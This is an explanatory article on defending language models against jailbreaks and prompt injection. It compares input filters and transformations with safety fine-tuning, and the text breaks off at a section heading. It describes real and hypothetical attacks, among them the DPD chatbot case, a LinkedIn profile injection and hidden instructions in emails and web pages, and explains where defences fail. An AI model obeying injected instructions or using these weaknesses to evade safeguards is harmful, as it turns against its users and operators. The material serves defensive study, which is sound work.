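# Preprocessing user inputs as a defence for language models, compared with safety training

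## Two places to defend a language model: its input and its training

Companies build chatbots, coding tools and email assistants on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models can write things their developers do not want them to write, such as abuse of a customer or help with a weapon, and some people try hard to make them do so. Developers can defend a model in two main places, its input and its training. At the input, software checks or changes a prompt, the text that goes into the model, before the model answers it. Training shapes the model so that it declines harmful requests itself.

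### How a model learns to refuse

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it calculates how likely each possible next token is, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The calculation uses the model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Training adjusts these numbers. Once a developer deploys a model, its weights normally stay fixed until the next version.

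Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, developers show the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model with a broad store of information. They then fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers and penalises others. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It is the most familiar training-time measure, meaning a defence built into the model's weights. Developers can leave some dangerous material out of the pretraining data, but a model can still write much of what it could before safety fine-tuning, which mostly changes when it will do so.

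### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. In a harmless example from January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD could not get news of a delivery from its chatbot. He asked it for a joke, then for a poem about the failings of automated customer service, and encouraged it to swear (Reuters, 2024). According to *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), the bot went on to call DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. DPD switched the AI component off and blamed an error after a system update, so the customer may have met less resistance than the company intended.

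A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone other than the user hides in data the model reads, and that turn the model against its user's intent. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan. NDTV reported that he then received a recruiter's message containing a job opportunity and a full flan recipe. The recruiter was the user, and presumably had not asked for a recipe. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, such attacks work because generative models combine the channel for data with the channel for instructions. The model receives a profile, a web page and the user's instructions as a single sequence of tokens.

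*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) treats jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. Separating the two helps when choosing a defence, because an injection arrives in material that the system can often identify as untrusted, whereas a jailbreak is written in the user's own words.

### One prompt on its way through a system

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a supplier. The supplier has hidden an instruction in the message that any AI reading it should recommend a larger order. Software around the model fetches the email and builds the full prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the email's text.

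An input layer acts before the main model reads the message. It might block the email if it detects the hidden line, delete the line, reword the whole message, or mark where the email begins and ends. Whatever remains goes to the model as tokens. Training happened months earlier, but it takes effect here because it set the weights that determine whether the model follows the hidden line or treats it as part of the email's content. Some systems also use an exchange classifier, which checks the model's answer together with the prompt and can withhold the answer from the user.

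The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction, between models and systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Developers can add a filter as another component. An input layer is therefore part of the system, while safety fine-tuning changes the model itself.

An input layer is basically either a filter or a transformation. A filter leaves the prompt unchanged and decides whether to pass it, block it or send it elsewhere, for example to a more cautious model. A transformation alters the prompt and passes the result on. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such guardrails, draw much the same distinction when they separate static defences from dynamic ones. A filter's mistake affects the whole prompt, and a user whose prompt it blocks will usually notice. A transformation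 can alter harmless prompts as well as attacks, so its mistakes may be small and hard to see. For example, a rewording that drops the word "not" can lead to a fluent answer to the wrong question.

Marking keeps the wording of a text and adds signs of where the text came from. Hines and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described a simple version that puts special symbols before and after an untrusted document, and a denser one that replaces every space with a special symbol. The system prompt explains the marks and tells the model to take no instructions from the marked text. *RAISED* (2026) applies the simple version to everything an AI agent's tools return, and notes that this requires no fine-tuning or second model.

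However, the attack still reaches the model after marking. The defence works only if the model acts on the marks, which depends on its training. Marks can also work in ways their designers did not intend. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that marks inserted every eight characters worked primarily by breaking up the attack's tokens, rather than by labelling the text.

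### Counting successes and mistakes

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of target requests, that get the forbidden result. A false positive is a harmless prompt that a defence blocks or treats as an attack. In an everyday example, Hogg (2025) reported in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* that the bank's chatbot objected to part of the bank's own name.

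The figures below are invented. They compare a model on its own with the same model behind an input filter, each given 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts.

| | Model alone | Filter and model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the filter blocks | none | 88 |
| Attacks the model refuses | 60 | 7 |
| Attacks that succeed | 40 | 5 |
| **Attack success rate** | **40%** | **5%** |
| Harmless prompts the filter blocks | none | 20 |
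| Harmless prompts the model refuses | 5 | 5 |
| **False-positive rate** | **0.5%** | **2.5%** |

The filter misses 12 attacks, and the model refuses seven of those. The filter's miss rate is therefore 12%, while the attack success rate of the whole system is 5%, and a reader needs to know which one a study reports. Many studies instead give the relative reduction in attack success, here (40 − 5) / 40, or 87.5%. That figure doesn't show the starting rate, since a fall from 8% to 1% is also an 87.5% reduction.

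Because attacks are usually rare, a filter with a false-positive rate of 2.5% can reject far more harmless prompts than attacks. If a service receives a million prompts and 1,000 of them are attacks, the filtered system stops 950 attacks and turns away about 25,000 harmless prompts, or some 26 for every attack it stops. Real rates vary widely. Luo and Han tested three combinations of layers on 250 harmless prompts, and the combinations rejected between 1.2% and 8% of them, while the undefended models rejected none. The test prompts are deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and harmful (one asks for a fictional character's credit card details), so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary traffic.

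An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of tries. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. With *p* at 5% and ten attempts, this is about 40%. For the same attack on the same model, averaging over all attempts would therefore give a success rate of 5%, while counting a request as broken when any attempt works would give 40%. Luo and Han observed this effect without using a jailbreak. They gave plain harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open chatbot, and it complied at least once with 58% of them when each was tried five times, and with 98% when each was tried 80 times.

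Researchers mostly use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and such judges both miss successful attacks and count failed ones as successes. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, also points out that a trivial defence can score as robust by always giving safe-looking but uninformative answers. A useful test therefore measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests as well as the number of attacks stopped.

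Finally, a result depends on what the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes three levels:

- A **white-box** attacker has full knowledge of the system, which for a language model includes the weights.
- A **grey-box** attacker knows part of it, for instance the model but not the filter in front of it.
- A **black-box** attacker can send prompts and see what comes back, and knows little or nothing else. This is the position of an ordinary customer.

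*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that considered input defences alongside training. It argued that developers should treat white-box robustness as an aspiration and concentrate on grey-box attackers, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't need a clever prompt. How much an attacker knows about the system is also separate from how persistent they are. Even a black-box attacker can mount an adaptive attack, which is one designed or optimised against a particular defence, by revising prompts in response to the model's replies.

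### The opening case for each approach

The argument for an input layer is largely practical. The layer needs no access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model can still add one. The same layer can process inputs for several models, and its operator can change it without retraining any of them. It can also target a known threat, such as jailbreaks that use an adversarial suffix. The suffix is a string, found by automated search, that the attacker adds to a request to prevent refusal. These strings tend to look like gibberish, and Jain and colleagues could detect them by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text.

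Preprocessing adds a step for every prompt, but that step need not be slow. The three combinations that Luo and Han recommend, some of which also check the model's answer, added from no appreciable delay to about 2.2 seconds per response.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, objects that external defences do not change the safety of the underlying model. An attack that gets past a preprocessing layer therefore reaches a model no safer than before. Safety fine-tuning instead changes how the model interprets a request, which draws on everything the model has learned about language and context. It adds no extra step to each query, and Xu and colleagues give its minimal overhead at run time as one reason for its popularity.

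Safety training also changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its trained refusals, even if they run it without the developer's filters. Further fine-tuning can remove those refusals, however. Another drawback of building the defence into the model is that a developer must repeat the training for each new model, which takes computing power, expertise and good data.

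The main worry about preprocessing is that it misclassifies or damages prompts. Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions, a rate they considered untenable for a filter that discards what it flags. Their other approach, paraphrasing every prompt, worked well in most settings but could make the model's answers worse. Both problems mostly affect users who meant no harm.

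Safety training may not cover every form a harmful request can take. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) notes that models trained to give safe answers may still fail on jailbreaks they have not seen. NIST calls this mismatched generalisation: a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so a request can arrive in a form that the model understands but has not learned to refuse. Adding safety examples narrows the gap but can also make the model refuse harmless requests, so training, like filtering, can produce false positives. Adding layers of defence does not remove the coverage problem, because many filters are themselves trained models, and NIST warns that their failures may coincide with those of the model they protect.

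### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs give the firmest but narrowest results. A proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has tried, but it doesn't apply to other kinds.

Researchers can compare many defences on equal terms by using fixed attacks, which they prepare without regard to the defence. These experiments can expose a weak defence, but they cannot establish that a seemingly strong one will hold against someone who studies it. Fixed attacks also become less effective over time. In pilot runs against leading commercial models, Luo and Han's attacks succeeded too rarely to allow much comparison. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, are closer to what a real opponent would do. NIST notes that machine-learning researchers have a history of publishing defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed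 against stronger ones. Still, a failed adaptive attack shows only that the defence withstood the methods and budget of the people who tried it.

Experiments that switch the preprocessing layer and the safety training on and off separately can measure what each adds to the other, at least for the models and attacks tested. Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to break its system, draw on more varied ideas than a single laboratory has. One verified success proves that the defence can be broken. A bounty that nobody wins is weaker evidence that it can't, because someone with more time, money or luck might still succeed. Deployed systems provide the only figures on real traffic, including how many harmless prompts a defence rejects, but their operators can count only the attacks they notice, and they choose which figures to publish.

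## How input transformations and filters work

A harmless prompt followed by a meaningless string can illustrate each method: "Suggest a recipe for lentil soup. vornit ;;blask quem//tor". The string is invented and is not a real attack, but it looks much like the adversarial suffixes that automated searches produce, so what each method does to it shows what would happen to a real suffix.

Most input defences rest on one of two assumptions. The first, behind paraphrasing, retokenisation and random perturbation, is that an attack depends on an exact string, so a small change breaks it but leaves an ordinary request readable. The second, behind prompt classifiers and models that delete injected text, is that a machine can recognise an attack by its meaning. Many jailbreaks are fluent stories or arguments that don't depend on an exact string, so a faithful rewording preserves the attack. Methods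 that judge meaning can in principle catch these jailbreaks, though the same story or argument may also fool the model doing the judging.

### Paraphrasing

A paraphrase layer asks a second language model to reword the prompt and passes only the rewording to the main model. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 with a one-line instruction and limited its output to 100 tokens. The soup prompt might become "Can you recommend a way to make lentil soup?" Ideally, the paraphraser preserves the meaning of a natural instruction but changes a gibberish attack string, which works only if it is reproduced exactly.

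If the request were harmful, the main model would now receive it in plain words, without the suffix, and would still have to refuse it. Paraphrasing therefore depends on safety training. Sometimes the paraphraser refuses first, and the main model receives that refusal instead of the prompt. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* counts this as an extra layer of filtering, but notes that a paraphraser with stricter rules than the main model can cause problems. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a harmless prompt instead of rewording it. The main model then treated the answer as a message from the user and replied with thanks for the information.

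Paraphrasing can also protect an agent, a model that uses tools and reads files, web pages and messages as it works. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) includes a rewriter that turns what the agent reads into "neutral, factual information only", to strip out the commanding tone of an injected instruction. The rewriter must keep code, file paths, structured data and numbers exactly as they were, because an agent can't use a reworded file path. An instruction inside a code comment would therefore presumably survive.

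Jain and colleagues recommended rewording a prompt only after a detector flags it as suspicious, because rewording can make answers worse. The first version of the defence in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) worked this way, using a classifier to pick out risky prompts and paraphrasing and marking only those.

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gate but replaces the suspicious prompt entirely. A small guard model writes a new prompt with three parts: a summary of the task, a list of risky elements, and guidelines for the response. If the classifier flagged the soup prompt, the guard model might summarise the task as a request for a recipe, list an unexplained string as a risk, and tell the main model to answer the cooking question and ignore the rest. Another model then scores the answer for safety.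 If the score is low, the guard model tries again with its earlier failures included in its input. Prompts that the classifier considers safe go straight to the main model, which protects the quality of ordinary answers but also lets through any attack that the classifier misses.

### Backtranslation

A paraphraser reads text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to manipulate it too. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, work from the model's draft answer instead, which an attacker controls less directly. The procedure has four steps:

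1. The main model drafts an answer to the prompt. If the draft is a refusal, the system returns a standard refusal and stops.
2. A second model reads the draft, without the prompt, and guesses what request led to it. Its instructions say to give the most harmful guess if several would fit.
3. The system checks the guess by calculating how likely the main model would be to write the opening of the draft in reply to it. If the fit is poor, the system discards the guess and returns the draft.
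4. Otherwise the main model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets the standard refusal. If it answers, the user gets the original draft.

For the soup prompt, the draft would be a recipe and the guess would be something like "Give me a recipe for lentil soup". The main model would answer that, so the user would receive the first draft unchanged. This is an advantage over paraphrasing, where the user gets an answer to reworded text.

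The method assumes that a harmful answer reveals the request behind it and that the main model refuses the request when someone puts it plainly. The third step protects innocent users from bad guesses, though it also releases a harmful draft whenever the guess fits badly. It measures fit as an average over the first *N* tokens of the draft,

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(O_i \mid S', O_1,\ldots,O_{i-1}),$$

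where *O* is the draft and *S′* the guessed request. This calculation needs the main model's token probabilities, so Wang and colleagues applied it only to open models. The added cost is modest. The guessing model can be a cheap one, and the second answer can stop after a few tokens, once it's clear whether the model is refusing.

Backtranslation is only partly an input layer, because it runs after the model has written a response. It inspects similar material to an exchange classifier, but its test is whether the main model refuses.

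### Splitting words differently

A gentler change keeps the text the same but alters how it is split into tokens. Many models use byte pair encoding (BPE). A BPE tokeniser has a table of merges ranked by priority, which it learned by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in a body of text, starting from single characters. To process a word, it splits the word into characters, then repeatedly applies the highest-priority merge available until none applies. A common word usually ends up as one token, and the same word is always split the same way.

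Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, made this process random. At each step the tokeniser drops each available merge with probability *p* and chooses from those that remain. In their example, standard BPE turns "unrelated" into a single token, whereas dropout can produce any of several divisions:

- un / relat / ed
- un / rel / ated

The method is ordinary BPE when *p* is 0 and splits every word into characters when *p* is 1. Provilkov and colleagues designed dropout to make translation models more robust, and used it only during training. Jain and colleagues applied it to prompts sent to a finished chatbot. The word "recipe" in the soup request might then reach the model as "rec" and "ipe", and the suffix would break up too.

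The method is based on the assumption that an attack depends on a particular combination of tokens, while the model can still read ordinary words in pieces because its training data included many misspelt and broken words. But safety training also uses text split in the normal way, so disrupting the attack can also weaken the model's refusal. Jain and colleagues found that some models became more willing to answer plain harmful requests, with no attack suffix, once dropout had split them up.

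Dropout also makes prompts longer. Provilkov and colleagues found that a *p* of 0.1 increased the number of tokens in languages such as English and French by about a quarter, and Jain and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.8. The defence's operator must also control the tokeniser, and a company that sends plain text to a rented model generally does not.

### Random changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, started from the observation that adversarial suffixes are fragile. Changing a small percentage of a suffix's characters often cut its success rate by more than a factor of ten. A defender doesn't know where the suffix is, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt and does so on several copies:

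1. It makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly changes *q*% of the characters in each. It can swap characters for random ones, insert extra characters, or overwrite one continuous patch.
2. The main model answers every copy.
3. A judge marks each answer as jailbroken or not. The judge can be another language model or a simple search for a telltale phrase.
4. The system takes a vote. The attack wins only if more than half the answers are jailbroken.
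5. The system picks one answer at random from those that agree with the vote and returns it.

The soup prompt has 58 characters, so a 10% swap changes five of them. On average, two of the five fall in the suffix and three in the request. One copy might read "Sugge3t a recipe for lenti! sowp. vorzit ;;blask qu%m//tor". A capable model can still infer what the user wants, but it is answering a damaged prompt. The operator also pays for *N* answers instead of one.

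The last step doesn't refuse anything. If the attack wins the vote, the system returns a jailbroken answer, so everything depends on how often a single altered copy defeats the attack. Suppose that happens with probability $\alpha$. Each copy gets its own random changes, so for 11 copies the chance that at least six defeat the attack is

$$\sum_{t=6}^{11}\binom{11}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{11-t}.$$

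With $\alpha$ at 0.7 this is about 92%. With $\alpha$ at 0.3 it is about 8%. The same formula gives the following results for other numbers of copies:

| Copies | Each copy defeats the attack 70% of the time | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 11 | 92% | 50% | 8% |
| 21 | 97% | 50% | 3% |

Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. Extra copies therefore improve a defence that already works fairly well against a brittle suffix. But a persuasive story in ordinary English remains readable after a few typing errors, so $\alpha$ may be below a half, in which case 11 copies protect the model less well than one. Robey and colleagues derive a mathematical guarantee from this sum, under a simplifying assumption about how many characters must change to break a suffix.

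Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, also rely on fragility, but they search for a disturbance that makes the model refuse instead of taking a vote. Their method alters the embedding of the prompt's last token (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model). It tries changes of different directions and sizes, checking each time whether the model now refuses. If any change produces a refusal within a set number of tries, the system blocks the prompt.

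The reasoning is that attackers usually find a jailbreak by making many small revisions to a request that the model refuses, so a working jailbreak should be surrounded by failed ones, and a disturbance in the right direction should bring the refusal back. A harmless prompt has no nearby refusal to recover. In brute-force tests, Lin and colleagues always found a disturbance that made the model refuse a jailbreak, and found none for harmless prompts. The method has to search for a disturbance that works because the effective strengths were scattered. Refusals and unaffected answers alternated as the noise grew, and very strong noise produced gibberish.

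Blocking a request after a single refusal stops more attacks than a majority vote, but it also blocks more harmless requests. If each of 11 independent disturbances has a 30% chance of bringing back a refusal, at least one will do so about 98% of the time, whereas a majority will do so only 8% of the time. If each disturbance has a 1% chance of making the model refuse a harmless request, the single-refusal rule will block about 10% of such requests.

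Some transformations use a fixed rule instead of randomness. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) places a rule-based transformation between the user and the model, and it needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities. Its threat model distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defence, attackers who know it exists but not which rule is in use, and attackers who know the rule. The paper claims no robustness against the last group, who can test and revise their prompts with the rule in place.

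### Erasing text before checking it

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use a procedure called erase-and-check, which removes parts of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what is left. The filter labels text harmful or safe. In its simplest form, the procedure checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed *d* tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the system blocks the prompt.

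Suppose an attacker adds a 12-token suffix to a harmful request, and the defence runs a filter on every version of the prompt with up to *d* = 20 tokens erased from the end. The version with 12 tokens erased is the original request, so if the filter would catch that request alone, it will catch the attack, whatever the suffix contains. Kumar and colleagues turn this argument into a certificate for every suffix of up to *d* tokens. The certificate assumes that the filter catches the original request and that the attack only adds tokens, so it doesn't cover attacks that reword the request.

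The soup prompt should pass every check. The main model then receives the whole prompt, including the suffix, so erase-and-check is a filter rather than a transformation. The filter must also label fragments such as "Suggest a recipe" as safe, and each extra check adds another chance of a false positive.

An attacker could also insert a block of tokens in the middle of the prompt or scatter tokens throughout it. Erase-and-check can cover both cases, but the number of checks grows quickly. For a prompt of 50 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20, it comes to:

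| What the attacker adds | What the procedure erases | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| A suffix | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block anywhere | Every run of up to 20 neighbouring tokens | 811 |
| Scattered tokens | Every possible set of up to 20 tokens | Over 100 trillion |

Kumar and colleagues built the filter in two ways. They asked Llama 2, a general-purpose chatbot, to classify each text, and they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much smaller model, on examples of harmful and safe prompts. DistilBERT's training examples included pieces of safe prompts so that it would learn not to flag such fragments. DistilBERT was up to 40 times faster than Llama 2, but it took an average of 28 seconds per prompt to cover just six scattered tokens.

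The paper also describes versions that need less computation but lack the certificate. One checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. Another repeatedly removes the token whose removal most increases the filter's harm score, on the theory that the tokens hiding the harmful request will go first.

### Cleaning

Cleaning removes or standardises part of a prompt and leaves the rest as the user wrote it. The simplest kind works on characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has several versions of many letters, so "soup" and the wide form "ｓｏｕｐ" mean the same to a reader but reach the tokeniser as different text. Unicode normalisation converts such variants to one standard form. Even its broadest version leaves a Cyrillic "о" unchanged, although it looks like a Latin "o", and invisible zero-width characters need a separate rule.

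*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025), a student project, combines several rules of this kind. Its system removes web addresses and known jailbreak patterns, tidies the spacing, and then replaces some words with synonyms. Rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they only catch patterns that someone thought of in advance. None of the character rules would remove the soup suffix, because it consists of ordinary letters and punctuation.

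A trained model can find such a suffix by its general appearance. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) splits the prompt into sentence-like segments. A small classifier labels each segment as normal text or part of a suffix, and the system deletes the flagged segments and joins the rest. The soup prompt would probably split after "soup.", so the main model would receive only the request for a recipe. Khachaturov and Mullins trained the classifier by attaching about 419,000 machine-generated suffixes to ordinary instructions. Those suffixes came from a few known attack programs, so the classifier might miss one written in fluent English.

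Two further rules reduce false positives. The system ignores a flagged segment if the segments on both sides look normal, because Khachaturov and Mullins found that adversarial suffixes rarely appear between normal text. It also ignores a segment that consists only of a word such as "question" or "answer". As with paraphrasing, a harmful request remains after the cleaning, so the main model has to refuse it.

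Injected instructions are harder to remove because they are often written in good English. Suppose a user asks an agent for a lentil soup recipe, and the agent opens a web page that also contains an instruction for AI readers to recommend a certain brand of pan. The instruction is suspicious because the user didn't ask about pans, not because of its spelling or fluency.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes injected instructions from retrieved text before an agent uses it. An ordinary language model checks whether the text contains an injected instruction and, if so, copies it out. Software then deletes the matching passage and gives the rest to the agent, which can continue the user's task. Blocking the whole page would also remove the content the user needs. Because the copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, the software searches for the same words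 in the same order and allows any characters between them. This loose matching could presumably delete some legitimate text as well.

The model that runs the agent can also do the checking. Shi and colleagues found that it could often spot an injected instruction it would otherwise have followed. They argue that earlier attempts failed because of weaker models and less careful prompts. The method still relies on the injection differing visibly from the user's task. If the user had asked which pan to buy, the planted sentence would be much harder to tell from honest advice.

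### Marking

Marking leaves the injected sentence in place and relies on something that the software knows for certain, namely which text came from outside. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* adds a third variant, encoding, to the delimiters and datamarking described above. Applied to a web page that reads "lentil soup", the three produce:

| Variant | What the model receives |
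|---|---|
| Delimiters | «lentil soup» |
| Datamarking | lentil^soup |
| Encoding (Base64) | bGVudGlsIHNvdXA= |

Base64 rewrites any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The system prompt tells the model that the document is in Base64 and that it should decode the text but obey nothing in it. The encoded document doesn't look like plain-English instructions, so the boundary between it and the prompt is very clear. However, the model must decode accurately while doing its task. GPT-3.5 made mistakes at this, so the paper recommends encoding only for the most capable models, which at the time meant GPT-4.

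The paper assumes that an attacker may learn the entire system prompt. Delimiters then offer little protection, because the attacker can include the closing symbol in the document, and the paper advises against them. Datamarking is harder to imitate if the system chooses a new mark for every request. A five-symbol mark drawn from a set of 20 symbols has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possibilities. A mark that only replaces spaces has no effect on text without spaces, so the paper suggests placing marks at random points between tokens.

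The choice of encoding also matters. ROT13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, is its own inverse, so text that is already in ROT13 would come out as readable English. The paper favours Base64, which anyone can reverse, although the paper calls it a one-way transformation. Base64 offers protection because it is hard to find ordinary text whose Base64 version reads as an instruction.

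Marking's inventors say it is not fully clear why the method works. They suggest that it may move the document's tokens into a different region of the model's internal representation. Google found that its marks worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, which makes its version of spotlighting closer to retokenisation. It concluded that the method would probably work poorly against attacks in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, where there is less to break up because one character can carry the meaning of a whole word. Google's marks roughly doubled the number of tokens in the untrusted text, typically adding 100 to 200.

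A related group of methods adds text around the prompt without changing the prompt itself. *RAISED* describes a version that repeats the user's task after every tool response, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's. The self-reminder in *A Layered Input-Output Defense* puts a safety note after the user's message for a similar reason. The position of the added text seems to matter. Google's warning to Gemini about injections was much more effective after the untrusted email than at the start of the conversation.

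### Filters that measure odd text

A perplexity filter makes the same assumption as the methods that disrupt strings, but it blocks the prompt instead of altering it. For a text *W* of *n* tokens, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(W)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

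A perplexity filter uses a language model to calculate how probable each token in a prompt is, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability of these tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold.

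Because the formula takes an average, a long prompt can hide a short suffix. Suppose, using invented figures, that the soup request and the suffix each have eight tokens, with perplexities of 20 and 5,000. Together they have a perplexity of about 316, which stands out. If the user writes 72 tokens about soup before the same suffix, the perplexity of the whole prompt falls to about 35.

A windowed filter avoids this by measuring the perplexity of short stretches and blocking the prompt if any of them is too high. Jain and colleagues chose windows of ten tokens. In the invented example, a window with the eight suffix tokens and two from the request has a perplexity of about 1,660, however long the prompt is. But a long prompt also contains more windows, and any of them might exceed the limit because of an unusual name or a line of code.

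Jain and colleagues set the threshold of their perplexity filter at the highest perplexity among a collection of plain harmful requests, so the filter was guaranteed to pass all of them. A perplexity filter checks for signs of an automated attack and does not assess what the prompt asks for, so it must work alongside a model that refuses harmful requests.

*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes an even simpler filter for detecting encoded or enciphered requests. Byte-pair encoding gives single tokens to strings that are common in its training text. Encoded text contains few such strings, so it breaks into many short tokens. The filter divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags a prompt when the result is unusually low. This needs a tokeniser but no language model or training. The filter would also flag a page that a spotlighting layer had put into Base64, so a system that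 used both would have to run the filter first.

### Filters that judge meaning

A prompt classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or safe. It gives each new prompt a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to block. Luo and Han name WildGuard and PromptGuard as models built for this purpose. Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 tuned for safety classification, can also serve as an exchange classifier.

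A good classifier would pass the soup prompt despite the suffix, since the user is only asking for a recipe. It could also block a fluent harmful request that a perplexity filter would miss. This depends on whether the attack is similar enough to the classifier's training examples and whether the classifier was trained for the task. Google found that a classifier it had fine-tuned to detect content violations flagged many harmless spam emails as injections, probably because spam resembled those violations.

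Long or disguised prompts are especially hard to check because the harmful passage may be encoded or make up only a small part of the text. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026), from the security company Silverfort, describes a system that works in stages. It first standardises the spacing, decodes anything that looks like Base64 and keeps both versions. It then cuts the text into overlapping chunks and examines each in a separate model call. Finally, a coordinating model combines the reports so that it can recognise an attack whose parts look innocent on their own. Together, the calls took up to three times as long as a single check.

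Filters can reduce the delay by running alongside the main model. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), the system sends the prompt to the main model and the defence simultaneously and withholds all output until the defence has decided. The user then waits only for the slower of the two. A transformation can't run in parallel this way because the main model can't start until the transformed prompt is ready.

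## How training-time safety measures work

Many input transformations rely on the main model to refuse harmful requests, and developers usually train it to do this in two stages. The model first learns to copy good answers through supervised fine-tuning, then learns from comparisons of better and worse answers to the same prompt through preference learning.

### Teaching a model to refuse

For supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. Training adjusts the weights to make each of these answers more probable, token by token. If *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer, training minimises

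$$-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $y_t$ is the answer's *t*-th token. The examples contain no bad answers, so nothing in this sum directly penalises a harmful one.

Preference learning adds the bad answers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices as a score, and the developer trains the main model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, does without the scoring model and learns from the pairs directly. Its loss is

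$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

- $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. For a request for help with a burglary, the preferred answer is a refusal. For a harmless question that merely sounds alarming, the developer can prefer the helpful answer and reject the refusal.
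- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. Each fraction shows how much more or less probable an answer has become since then.
- $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all training pairs.

At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the refusal ten times more probable and the harmful answer a thousand times less probable, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.34.

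*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains why no scoring model is necessary. If a developer rewards a model with a score $r(x,y)$ and penalises it for moving away from the reference, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. A comparison between two answers to one prompt depends only on the difference between their scores, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels and the bracket in the DPO loss remains.

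### Refusals that depend on the first few words

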